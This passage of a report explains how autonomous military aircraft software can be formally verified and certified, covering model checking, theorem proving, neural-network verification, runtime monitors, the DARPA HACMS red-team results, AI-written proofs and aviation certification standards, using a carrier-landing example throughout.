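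The operators have to make the same kind of decision about the landing. If they let the fuel rule override the crosswind rule, the team should run the check again, because the fuel rule still conflicts with the requirement to abort when the deck is foul. If the deck requirement takes priority, the fuel rule becomes "with less than 800 kilograms and a clear deck, do not abort".

The team could instead change what it assumes about the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) presents a way to compute restrictions on the environment that would make an impossible specification achievable. For the landing, one such restriction is that strong crosswind never coincides with low fuel. The weather doesn't guarantee this, but the ship might be able to help by turning into the wind when a low-fuel aircraft is approaching, in which case the assumption has to become a requirement on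 the ship.

Some requirements conflict only over time. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives the example of a controller that must answer every request for a shared resource but may grant access only when an outside signal permits it. If the signal never comes, the controller cannot meet both requirements. "Every approach must eventually end in a landing on the ship" and "never land on a foul deck" have the same problem, because the deck might stay foul. The two rules don't contradict each other at any single moment, so an engineer comparing them for one approach could miss the conflict.

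Realisability checks have practical limits. Chakraborty and colleagues checked their requirements one category at a time, so the checks could miss a conflict between a safety rule and a communication rule. The tool timed out on some groups, crashed on one, and did not account for probabilities. It did find a real conflict over when the robot should confirm a spoken command, and many cases where nobody had specified the robot's starting condition.

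### Four ways to check a design

Realisability concerns the requirements alone. Once a design exists, the team can check whether it meets them. The Department of Defense lists four techniques under formal verification. These techniques need different inputs and give different guarantees.

| Technique | Input | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model of the system and a formula | The formula is true in every run of the model, or the tool returns a run that breaks it |
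| Theorem proving | A mathematical description of the design or program, a property, and usually help from an expert | The property follows from the description, even with unlimited values or steps |
| Static analysis | Source code or a design, which the tool examines without running it | A sound tool that reports no errors has ruled out the kinds it covers, such as buffer overflows. It may also raise false alarms |
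| Runtime verification | A formula and the data from a running system | The observed run has or has not broken the formula so far. Future runs are not covered |

A small example shows how model checking works. An aircraft begins its final approach with 960 kilograms of fuel. The crosswind is either light or strong, and the deck is clear. In strong wind, the aircraft aborts if it has at least 800 kilograms of fuel and lands if it has less. After an abort, it tries again if its predicted fuel at the end of the next approach is at least 800 kilograms, and otherwise flies ashore. The prediction assumes that an approach uses 150 kilograms, but a queue can raise the actual use to 220. The model ignores the fuel used in climbing away.

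The aircraft has 960 kilograms of fuel at one decision and can have either 810 or 740 at the next. These three fuel levels and two kinds of wind give six decision states. A run can end with a landing in light wind, a landing in strong wind or a diversion, which adds three more states. The model checker explores all nine states and finds five runs.

| First approach | Queue | Second approach | Ending |
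|---|---|---|---|
| 960 kg, light wind | | | Lands |
| 960 kg, strong wind | Short | 810 kg, light wind | Lands |
| 960 kg, strong wind | Short | 810 kg, strong wind | Diverts with 810 kg |
| 960 kg, strong wind | Long | 740 kg, light wind | Lands |
| 960 kg, strong wind | Long | 740 kg, strong wind | Lands in strong wind |

The property "never divert with less than 800 kilograms" is true in all five runs. The last run violates "never land in strong wind", so the tool returns that run as a counterexample. The team can replay it in a simulator as a test.

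The run shows that the aircraft should plan for the long queue. If it plans for every approach to use 220 kilograms of fuel, it diverts right after the first abort and both properties are true. But this result depends on the starting fuel, because an aircraft that began with 780 kilograms in strong wind would still land in that wind.

A realistic model is much larger. If fuel ranges from 600 to 1,500 kilograms and crosswind from 0 to 20 knots, both in steps of one, and the deck is either clear or foul, there are 37,842 possible states. A second aircraft with its own values would raise the number to about 1.4 billion. Model checkers can avoid visiting every state separately, but this growth is the main reason engineers simplify their models.

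Theorem proving can avoid the count. Suppose the aircraft starts its first approach with at least 800 kilograms of fuel and no approach uses more than 220. If it has at least 800 at one decision, it will try again only if subtracting 220 leaves at least 800, so it must also have at least 800 at the next decision. By induction, this is true for any starting fuel above the minimum and any number of approaches, whereas a tool that lists sequences can check only a finite number of them. Under these assumptions, the wind rule and the fuel rule can never apply together, so they cannot conflict. The operators still need a priority rule in case a fuel leak breaks the assumptions.

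Farrell and colleagues used this approach on software for a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages in orbit. They modelled the code in Dafny, a language in which the programmer writes what must be true before and after each procedure, and an automatic prover checks it. They also generated runtime monitors from the same requirements and ran them in simulation and on a physical test bed, where the monitors identified violations. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) describes a more automated route, in which a tool called Ogma generates monitors for robots from FRET's output.

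Static analysis needs the least preparation. In the landing software, it could reveal that the program divides by zero if no wind reports arrive during the three seconds over which it averages them. It would not reveal that the programmer had typed 15 knots instead of 10, because nothing in the code shows that 10 is correct.

### A drone and the Rules of the Air

Webster and colleagues used model checking to find out whether a drone's decision-making software would follow the same rules as a human pilot. They chose three rules from the UK's Rules of the Air, which are about 15,000 words long. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. An aircraft must not taxi without permission. The first two rules can conflict when a drone near an aerodrome meets another aircraft head-on.

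Their formula for left turns applied only when no object was approaching, so they had already decided to put collision avoidance first. A simple model of the drone satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds. They then wrote a more capable version with 44 plans and explicit beliefs and goals. Checking one rule on this version took minutes or hours.

Webster and colleagues removed the priority from the code to see whether the method could find a realistic mistake. Without it, the drone would start turning right to avoid the other aircraft, then turn left to follow its route. The model checker found the fault when they checked the collision rule.

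They also made the drone turn left if the other aircraft was clearly starting to turn left, as a sensible pilot would. This was safer but violated the original formula, so they had to rewrite the formula to cover three cases, depending on whether the other aircraft intended to turn left, intended to turn right or had not made its intention clear.

This is a general problem with rules written for people. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that drives briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues concluded that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into specifications that tools could check. Webster and colleagues had avoided part of this difficulty by choosing clear rules and leaving out those with specific heights and distances.

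### From STPA to formulas and tests

STPA produces constraints in English, and an engineer has to choose which ones to formalise and how. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Leveson (2015), in *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA*, propose a step-by-step method and demonstrate it on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe distance from the car in front.

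The analysts first listed the variables that determine whether a command is safe. For the "accelerate" command, these were distance, speed, brake and cruise control mode, with 72 combinations of values. The analysts reduced these to 12 by requiring only that every pair of values appear together at least once, then to 6 by removing those that the system's rules exclude. They marked each remaining combination as hazardous or not, and wrote the hazardous ones as constraints in temporal logic.

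The next step is to build a model of the software's safe behaviour and check it against the formulas. Another tool then generates tests by following paths through the same model. In the demonstration it produced 487 tests, or 197 without duplicates, which together covered every requirement from the STPA.

For the landing, the unsafe control action "the aircraft aborts for crosswind when its fuel is too low" gives the formula G ((fuel < 800 and deck clear) → not abort). To create a test, an engineer can use the model checker to try to prove that the aircraft never has low fuel, strong wind and a clear deck at the same time. If this claim is false, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that leads to the dangerous decision, such as the abort and long queue in the fifth run above.

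Checking only pairs of values saves work, but it can miss a hazard that occurs only when three values combine. For example, the checks might cover every pairing of low fuel, strong wind and a foul deck but never all three together.

Abdulkhaleq and colleagues explain that the cruise control model satisfied every formula because they had built it from the same requirements. The check showed that they had copied the requirements into the model correctly, but not that the software in a car would behave the same way. The tests could provide that evidence, since engineers can run them on the real software.

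One formula in the demonstration does not match its English requirement. The requirement is that the controller should not accelerate when it has reached the safe distance. The formula instead requires the controller to accelerate when the distance is greater than the safe distance, the car is below its desired speed, the system is in cruise mode and the driver is not braking. A controller that always accelerated would satisfy this formula and hit the car in front. The correct formula for the English requirement is G (distance ≤ safe distance → not accelerate).

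### Neural networks

Engineers can usually match the steps of a program written by a person to requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that, as a result, developers cannot directly apply traceability and formal analysis, and often only test the network on data they kept out of training. But the network is still a fixed calculation, so a tool can prove some facts about it.

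A proof usually shows that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range. For example, a tiny network might measure how far a wind reading x is from 9 knots. One neuron outputs the larger of x − 9 and 0, the other outputs the larger of 9 − x and 0, and the network adds the two outputs. An engineer might want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5 when x is between 8 and 10.

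Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the simplest upper limit for the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the property. The tool then splits the range at 9. Below 9 the first neuron outputs zero, and above 9 the second does, so the sum cannot exceed 1 in either half. This proves the property for every reading between 8 and 10, including the infinitely many that no test would try. However, each neuron may need its own split, which can double the number of cases, so a network of 300 neurons could require up to 2<sup>300</sup> cases.

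The standard example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that use five inputs to advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Researchers first proved properties of these networks with a tool called Reluplex. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, which limits it to bounded regions of the inputs. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each check in the 2026 competition for such tools had a limit of 116 seconds.

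The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. The tools attempt to check 18 properties of it, some of which allow changes to a single pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. But the competition includes other modern designs only in reduced form. The vision transformers have two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The object detector, a version of the widely used YOLO, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and has a much smaller core than the original.

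The verifiers are also complicated programs that may contain bugs. The competition organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, and one benchmark includes hidden counterexamples. Two researchers built the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, in about two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on a processor that rounds, so a verifier's result can differ from the network's actual behaviour when an output is very close to the limit.

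Apart from the problem of size, requirements for networks that use cameras are hard to state formally. For a network that controls the engines, an engineer could write "when the aircraft is below 50 metres and aborting, command at least 90% power", because the inputs and outputs are physical quantities. "Recognise a ship" has no such formula because nobody can list which arrangements of pixels show a ship, which is also why the program needs a neural network.

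Researchers instead take a photograph that the network classifies correctly and try to prove that the answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. In the competition's vision transformer checks, each value can change by up to 1/255, or about one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image. A proof shows that no change within that limit, deliberate or accidental, alters the answer for that photograph, but it does not cover other photographs or the same ship in fog. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes similar work on aircraft landing by Kouvaros and others, who proved robustness guarantees for a network that finds reference points for estimating the aircraft's position.

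Another substitute is a description of the scene instead of the pixels. One competition network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers attached it to a second network that generates those images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two values for the surroundings. A tool can then prove how the aircraft will steer for a range of positions. The proof covers only images that the second network can generate, so it may not apply to a wet taxiway if that network was never trained to generate one.

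*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that early guidance from aviation regulators in Europe and the United States calls for verification against a formal specification and evidence of stable behaviour across the full range of operating conditions. Proofs about selected properties or small regions can contribute to that evidence, but they leave most of the range to testing.

### Proving the monitor instead

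With runtime assurance, the team proves that the monitor, the switch and a simpler backup controller keep the aircraft safe whatever the network commands, so it does not need to prove anything about how the network makes decisions. The Department of Defense describes this as a deterministic "wrapper" that can hold any algorithm fitting its interface.

For the landing, suppose the monitor must keep an abort possible and checks the height twice a second. Whatever the network does, the aircraft can sink at no more than 4 metres per second, and it loses at most 18 metres between the abort command and the start of the climb. The monitor lets the network continue only if the aircraft is at least 20 metres above the deck. The aircraft can sink at most 2 metres before the next check, which leaves at least 18, so an abort will still work. The same argument applies after every check, so this is another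 proof by induction.

The proof depends on several conditions. The sink and climb figures must be right in all the weather the aircraft will fly in. The height measurement must be accurate and should not come from the untrusted network. The monitor and the backup need enough computing time, and the network must be unable to switch them off. Hobbs and colleagues found failures of this kind in their STPA of a monitored wingman, such as a calculation that overran its time slot.

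The backup must also have a safe action available. Below 20 metres, the monitor can no longer guarantee an abort, so at that height it must either abort or commit to the landing. With 700 kilograms of fuel, aborting is dangerous. If the deck is also foul, neither option is safe, even if the switch is proven to work. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example of a car with weakening brakes, where a monitor can detect the problem but cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, drive only in easier conditions or stop altogether.

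The safety limit in the example depends on one number, but a real limit depends on height, speed, angle, wind, fuel and the positions of other aircraft, all changing together. The Department of Defense calls defining this limit and checking it in real time a significant challenge. If the limit is too loose, the monitor acts too late, and if it is too strict, the aircraft keeps aborting good approaches.

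Vision is harder still, because the monitor has to detect when the camera network is wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* attributes one approach to earlier work, which is to check whether the points the network finds in an image are geometrically consistent. A simple program can do this without recognising a runway itself, but it will miss errors that are geometrically consistent, such as when the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway.

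### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

A formal proof shows that a model of the system satisfies a stated property under certain assumptions. If the property, the model or any of the assumptions is wrong, the aircraft can be unsafe even though the proof is correct.

In the fault found by the STPA of the landing, the aircraft estimates the crosswind from its sideslip at altitude. In the formula G (crosswind > 10 → abort), "crosswind" is a variable in the software. The faulty aircraft aborts whenever that variable exceeds 10, so it satisfies the formula. The proof does not connect the variable to the wind over the deck. The verification of the drone in the Rules of the Air study has the same limitation. The formulas for the more capable version of the drone concern the software's beliefs, so the drone breaks no rule if it fails to notice an approaching aircraft.

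Requirements can also be wrong when the design is right. Backes and colleagues found that a component for choosing between sensor readings did not meet its requirement. The requirement was to use a third source when two sensors disagreed, but if one of the sensors agreed with the third source, the design averaged those two values. The experts decided that the design was better and changed the requirement. This was probably sensible, but such changes were common enough for Backes and colleagues to list them among their lessons. A team under pressure could edit an inconvenient requirement in the same way until the proof succeeded. Gacek and colleagues saw engineers change component requirements to get a proof, until nobody could build the components.

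A proof also does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as the turning ship in the landing example. Leahy and colleagues note that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they do not know about.

Teams can reduce this risk by testing the assumptions. The landing proofs rely on the assumptions that an approach never uses more than 220 kilograms of fuel, that the aircraft loses no more than 18 metres before it climbs, and that the software's crosswind figure matches the wind over the deck. Testers can measure all three in flight. If one approach uses 240 kilograms, they know which proof no longer applies.

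## What has formal verification achieved in practice, and at what cost?

The best defence evidence for formal verification comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run from 2012 to 2017 by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA paid researchers to rebuild the software of several vehicles and prove that it was secure, and paid another team to try to break in. HACMS did not try to prove that a vehicle makes good decisions, but it put proven software on real aircraft and gave skilled attackers several chances to find weaknesses that the proofs had not covered.

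### A quadcopter and a helicopter

The researchers worked on a small commercial quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the first attack, before anyone had changed the software. The "Red Team" of attackers had six weeks with the vehicles, the documents and the source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. They broke into the helicopter within an hour, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues).

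By the end of the first phase the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the researchers had proved three properties of the whole system:

- The software is memory safe, so an attacker cannot use an oversized message to overwrite other parts of memory.
- The aircraft drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reaches the aircraft eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

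The third property doesn't cover messages that never arrive, so jamming can still cut the operator off. The Red Team had another six weeks with the code and failed to break in by radio.

The second phase was closer to a real programme, which can rarely replace all of its software. The researchers added an unverified camera application, running on Linux, to the same computer as the critical code. They separated the two with seL4, a small operating system kernel with a proof that a program in one partition cannot interfere with another. They gave the Red Team full administrator rights inside the camera's partition, but the attackers could not get out of it on either the quadcopter or the helicopter. During one flight they destroyed the quadcopter's camera application, and the aircraft flew on normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

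In the last phase, the attacks came from inside the helicopter. A virus on a doctored USB device failed to spread through the mission computer, and malicious camera software failed to change the route. Boeing's engineers had done the work on the helicopter with some help from the researchers, which suggests that a contractor can use these methods without employing the people who invented them.

### What the proofs left out

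Neither aircraft was fully verified. Cofer and colleagues left most of the tool that assembled the final software from its verified parts unverified. The helicopter's flight computer kept a commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer running seL4 stood between it and the outside world. They also assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that an authorised user may order anything, including a crash. An attacker with stolen credentials would therefore have had full control.

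Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) gives the Red Team's account. It credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but vulnerabilities remained at the end. One aircraft breached its geofence. The testers also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its deceleration poorly. Draper Laboratory attributes both problems to specifications that did not match what people intuitively wanted. Other weaknesses were in communications security, much of which the programme had excluded from the start, or arose because users thought the tools guaranteed more than they did.

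The proof of the carrier landing's monitor relies on an assumed height loss of 18 metres. The ground vehicle is a real case of the risk in relying on such an assumption.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) gives a more triumphant account, in which nobody has hacked the Little Bird "to this day". This is compatible with the Red Team's findings, since the testers found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. But DARPA's account does not mention that a geofence failed, and for an autonomous aircraft a geofence violation may matter as much as a break-in.

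### Since the programme ended

Before HACMS finished, its researchers had studied how to use the tools on small ground robots, kits that make military trucks autonomous, shipboard control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Some studies produced a working demonstration and others only a report. By 2025 DARPA said it had applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and that many of the tools had gone to the armed services for further development and operational use. It does not name the fielded systems or say how many there are.

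*DARPA Showcases Hacker Proof Software at 2021 DEF CON* (Potomac Officers Club, 2021) reports that DARPA also invited outsiders to attack the quadcopter at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2021, and none succeeded. This adds little to the Red Team's result, because a few days at a conference is a weaker test than six weeks with the source code.

Two later programmes address practical obstacles. SafeDocs produced tools for building secure parsers, the routines that read incoming data, which attackers often exploit. PROVERS is developing tools that guide engineers without training in formal methods and reduce the work of repairing a proof after the software changes. DARPA admits that existing formal methods tools are less polished than ordinary software tools and take more time and training at the start.

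The same document claims that DARPA's tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across "nearly all existing and future DoD systems". This is hard to reconcile with the lessons from HACMS. Fisher and colleagues, two of whom worked at DARPA, advised engineers not to try to verify all of a system's code, and not to verify existing code, because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. There is good evidence for the more modest claim that a verified kernel can contain the damage from old software around it.

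### Seventy-four requirements from Lockheed Martin

HACMS started from security properties that its researchers chose. *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020), a study by NASA researchers, is more useful for judging what happens when someone formalises requirements that other engineers wrote in ordinary English. It uses ten problems that Lockheed Martin had published to test formal tools, each with written requirements and a model in Simulink, a common tool for designing control systems. The problems include an autopilot, a monitor for faulty sensors, a small neural network and an algorithm that guides a drone after a moving target.

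The team wrote 69 of the 74 requirements in FRET's restricted English, then used a model checker to check 64 of them against the Simulink models. The models satisfied 23 requirements and violated 23, and the tool reached no answer on the other 18 within its two-hour limit. The team therefore got a definite answer for 46 of the 74 requirements, or 62%.

Of the five requirements that the team did not formalise, one was trivial, one fell outside the model, and one had a condition that had to persist for ten seconds, which FRET could not yet express. The other two were unclear, and the team could not work out what they meant even though it included a control engineer as its domain expert.

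One pair of requirements conflicted. They concerned an autopilot in its "transition" state:

- It shall change to "standby" when the pilot is in control.
- It shall change to "nominal" when the system is supported and the sensor data is good.

Each rule looks complete when read separately, but the conditions in both can be true at once, and the autopilot can't enter two states. The model satisfied the first rule, so the checker reported a violation of the second and gave the case that caused it. The team fixed the conflict by adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second rule.

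Another requirement took four attempts. When the autopilot's "roll hold" mode engages, it keeps the aircraft banked at a reference angle. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the reference must be 30 degrees in the same direction. The team's first version applied only when the whole condition changed from false to true, and they saw in FRET's simulator that this was not what they meant. The second hid the moment of engagement inside a variable. The third expressed it properly, and the checker then found a violation. The aircraft was level at one step and banked 90 degrees to one side at the next, when roll hold engaged. The reference should have been 30 degrees to that side, but the model set it to zero because it used the angle from the previous step.

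Mavridou and colleagues then rewrote the requirement to match the model, so that the reference equals the previous roll angle, and proved that version. However, they concluded that the model was probably wrong. The rewritten requirement would be a bad one to keep because it drops the 30-degree limit that the original was meant to impose. An aircraft banked at 60 degrees a moment earlier would hold 60 degrees.

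A violation means that the formula and the model disagree. Somebody then has to find out whether the fault is in the English requirement, its translation into a formula or the design, so the 23 violations cannot be read as 23 design errors. The ten problems are also not a live programme, although Lockheed Martin's experts meant them to be typical of flight-critical software.

The 18 undecided cases may be the most important result for autonomy, because the checker was least able to decide the requirements closest to what an autonomous aircraft has to do. The undecided cases include all seven requirements for the drone guidance algorithm and all four for the neural network. They also include the autopilot requirements that concerned the whole aircraft. The checker produced results only for the autopilot requirements that the team could check against a single component.

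### Collision avoidance

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to tell airline pilots when to climb or descend to avoid a mid-air collision. (ACAS Xu, which uses neural networks, is the version for uncrewed aircraft.) In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used a theorem prover to establish the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice is safe. They then compared the system's actual advice with those safe regions, but did not try to prove the entire system correct.

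"Safe" had an exact meaning. If the pilot follows the advice, the other aircraft never comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A simplified example with invented figures shows where such a region comes from. Two aircraft approach each other in level flight, closing at 800 feet per second, with the other aircraft 50 feet higher. The system advises a descent of 25 feet per second, and the pilot takes five seconds to respond. If the aircraft will be within 500 feet horizontally after t seconds, the advice is safe when

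50 + 25(t − 5) ≥ 100

which gives t ≥ 7. The system therefore has to speak up at least seven seconds ahead, when the aircraft are still 6,100 feet apart. The real proof also covers the time the aircraft takes to reach its new rate of descent.

In the comparison, the researchers found cases where the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice outside the safe region. Not all of these cases would end in a collision, because the system can change its advice a few seconds later. The researchers later extended the proof to allow for such changes. The cases gave the developers specific encounters to examine.

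The theorem assumes that the pilot responds in time and strongly enough, and that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant vertical speed. A hostile drone could not be relied on to do that, and even a friendly pilot might turn. Applying the result to military aircraft would require weaker assumptions, which would shrink the safe regions.

### The price of seL4

The seL4 kernel is only about 10,000 lines of C. Its team estimated that they spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct, and nine on research and better proof tools. The last two figures give the 20 person-years that people usually quote. Fisher and colleagues compare it with other verified software:

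| Software | Size | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13, plus 9 on tools |
| CompCert, a C compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 |
| Quark, a web browser | 5,500 lines of code and proof | 0.5 |

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives only 200,000 lines of proof for seL4, but dates them to 2009. The larger figure comes from a later paper and probably includes proofs the team added after 2009.

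Verifying seL4 took much more effort than verifying CompCert, partly because its requirements were harder to write. A compiler is correct if the program it produces does the same as the program it was given, but no comparably short statement describes what a kernel should do. The requirements for an autonomous aircraft are harder to write than those for either a compiler or a kernel.

Formally verified software can also be slower. Sending a message between programs took 227 processor cycles in the verified kernel seL4 and 206 in a comparable unverified one. Each shortcut that speeds up a program adds another case to prove, so the researchers stopped when the result was fast enough. Haugh and colleagues warn that even after delivery, any change to a formally developed system may invalidate its proofs unless someone applies the methods again. That could have ruled out the approach for a drone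 whose software is updated every few weeks.

Verification techniques that take less effort prove less. Facebook's static analyser, Infer, took under ten minutes to analyse a change to the company's mobile apps, but it checked for only two kinds of error. Before 2026, a programme mostly had to choose between a weak guarantee for a lot of code and a strong guarantee for very little.

### Proofs written by Claude

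In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods firm, reduced the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

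The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. Each library already had small test programs for fuzzing. The verification project turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that they hold for every input up to a size limit, not only for those already tried. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that 239 such programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

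Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading data files. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report, gives these figures and puts a typical proof at about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

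People would have needed more than 4,000 person-years to write 180 million lines of proof at the rate of the seL4 team, which wrote 480,000 lines in 11 person-years. This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because its proofs may be far wordier and "never crashes" is a much weaker property than seL4's full correctness. Even with a generous allowance for these differences, no group of human experts could have done this. One estimate from 2006 put the number of experts in formal methods worldwide at fewer than 5,000. The project also went against the HACMS advice to leave existing code alone.

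Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because a small, separate program checks every step and rejects any invalid proof, and the model then has to try again. The result can therefore be trusted even if the model makes mistakes, and nobody has to read the 180 million lines. A model could also help with updates by redoing the proofs overnight after each change, although the published results concern software libraries, not aircraft.

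The remaining work is in choosing what to prove. Claude's main property needed no discussion with operators, because nobody wants a library to crash. In another part of the project, Claude proved that a compression routine in Linux follows its published standard, so that requirement was already written down. The carrier aircraft has no such document. Its software could satisfy the no-crash property and still reject good landings until the aircraft ran out of fuel. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, identify specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions as the bottleneck in *The proof is in the spec* (2026). Before proofs became easier to produce, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues had already reported in *Assured Autonomy* (2020) that a lack of clear requirements was holding back the verification of autonomous systems.

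AI can also help translate requirements into formulas. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) combined an older version of Claude with a verification tool so that engineers could start from plain English, and tried it on nine of the Lockheed Martin systems. A model would probably produce a formula even for the two requirements that baffled the domain expert, but nobody could tell whether either formula was right without asking the person who wrote the requirement.

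The other gap is in models of the physical world. Engineers have to measure physical behaviour, such as the airflow behind a moving ship or the braking of the HACMS ground vehicle, because no manual defines it the way a RISC-V processor's manual defines what every instruction does. As proofs become easier to produce, these measurements become more valuable, because more of the safety argument depends on them.

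### Getting a certifier to accept a proof

Civil aviation has the most developed rules for using proofs as evidence. Its main software standard, DO-178C, sets as many as 71 objectives, depending on how much harm a failure could do. *Are You Qualified For This Position?* (Cofer, 2015) summarises the standard's purpose as showing that the software implements its requirements and nothing else. The standard does not assess whether the requirements are good. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers meet some objectives by proof. For example, a model checker can show that an autopilot's detailed requirements comply with its higher-level ones.

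DO-333 requires the method to be sound, meaning that it never gives a property as true when it may be false. Developers usually cite peer-reviewed papers as evidence of soundness. But a sound method can have a faulty implementation. During the Lockheed Martin study, the model checker failed to detect a circular definition in the autopilot model, and the tool's developers confirmed the bug.

That is the reason for tool qualification, a separate process under a companion standard, DO-330. A tool needs it when it replaces or automates a certification step and nobody checks its output. The burden depends on what could go wrong. For the most critical software:

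| Use of the tool | Level |
|---|---|
| It produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | 1 (strictest) |
| It checks the software, and the team uses the result to skip other work too | 4 |
| It checks the software and could miss an error, but replaces only that check | 5 |

At level 5, the user only has to test that the tool does what the project needs. From level 4 upwards, the tool must meet essentially the same objectives as flight software, which few research tools could do. Suppose the carrier team uses a model checker to prove that its abort logic meets the crosswind requirement. Level 5 is enough if the proof only replaces a manual review of that logic, but the team needs level 4 if it also wants to use the proof to cancel some of the tests on the final code. Cancelling tests would save the most money, but the rules make it expensive by requiring the higher level.

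One way to avoid this is to qualify a small proof checker instead of the large tool that finds the proof. Cofer raised the idea in 2015 without endorsing it, and it suits AI-written proofs well. A language model probably could not meet the objectives for flight software, but it might not need to if a qualified checker examines everything it writes. Someone would still have to show that the checker is given the right formula and an accurate model of the program.

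Machine learning fits these rules badly because DO-178C, which dates from 2011, relies on traceability that trained networks lack. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and left more independent systems for later. The Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap the same year that describes how it plans to proceed but gives applicants no method of compliance. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint development standard since 2019. A team that wanted approval for the carrier aircraft under the older rules would do best to keep the abort decision and its monitor in ordinary code, where a proof can count towards certification, and treat the network's output as untrusted.

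## How does task-based certification work, and where has it been tried?

With task-based certification, officials approve a system one task at a time. A carrier aircraft, for example, might be approved to land on a ship in daylight before it is approved to land at night or refuel in the air. The Department of Defense describes the method as a shift from checking individual requirements on a pass/fail basis to judging whether a system can perform essential tasks where it is meant to work. Testers still need criteria for each task, but meeting every requirement no longer guarantees approval. A system that works well only in a narrow range of conditions can enter service for use in those conditions.

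Armed forces already qualify people in stages. Costello and Xu, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, describe how a US Navy helicopter pilot becomes an aircraft commander, the person responsible for decisions on board. During a squadron posting of about three years, the pilot qualifies as a second pilot, completes a syllabus, builds up flying hours and passes an oral examination. Learning to land at unprepared sites, such as a field beside a road, takes 17 training events and 36 flying hours. The commanding officer then decides whether to trust the pilot's judgement when things do not go as planned. This last step is the hardest to transfer to a machine because it has no fixed standard.

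### From a task to a certificate

The test team first needs a task with a clear start and end. For example, "land on the ship after a mission" starts when the ship clears the aircraft to approach and ends when the aircraft has stopped on the deck or left for the airfield. "Fly the mission" is too broad to test, and "measure the crosswind" is too narrow to be useful by itself.

The team then breaks the landing into subtasks: follow the approach path, check the wind, check the deck, decide whether to abort, and either land or climb away. Testing each subtask separately makes a fault easier to locate. The team also has to test them together, because an aircraft that can do each one may still take too long to decide whether to abort.

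Testers should score wrong landings and wrong aborts separately, because an aircraft that never lands in too much wind may achieve this by aborting good approaches. They should also measure fuel used and time taken to decide.

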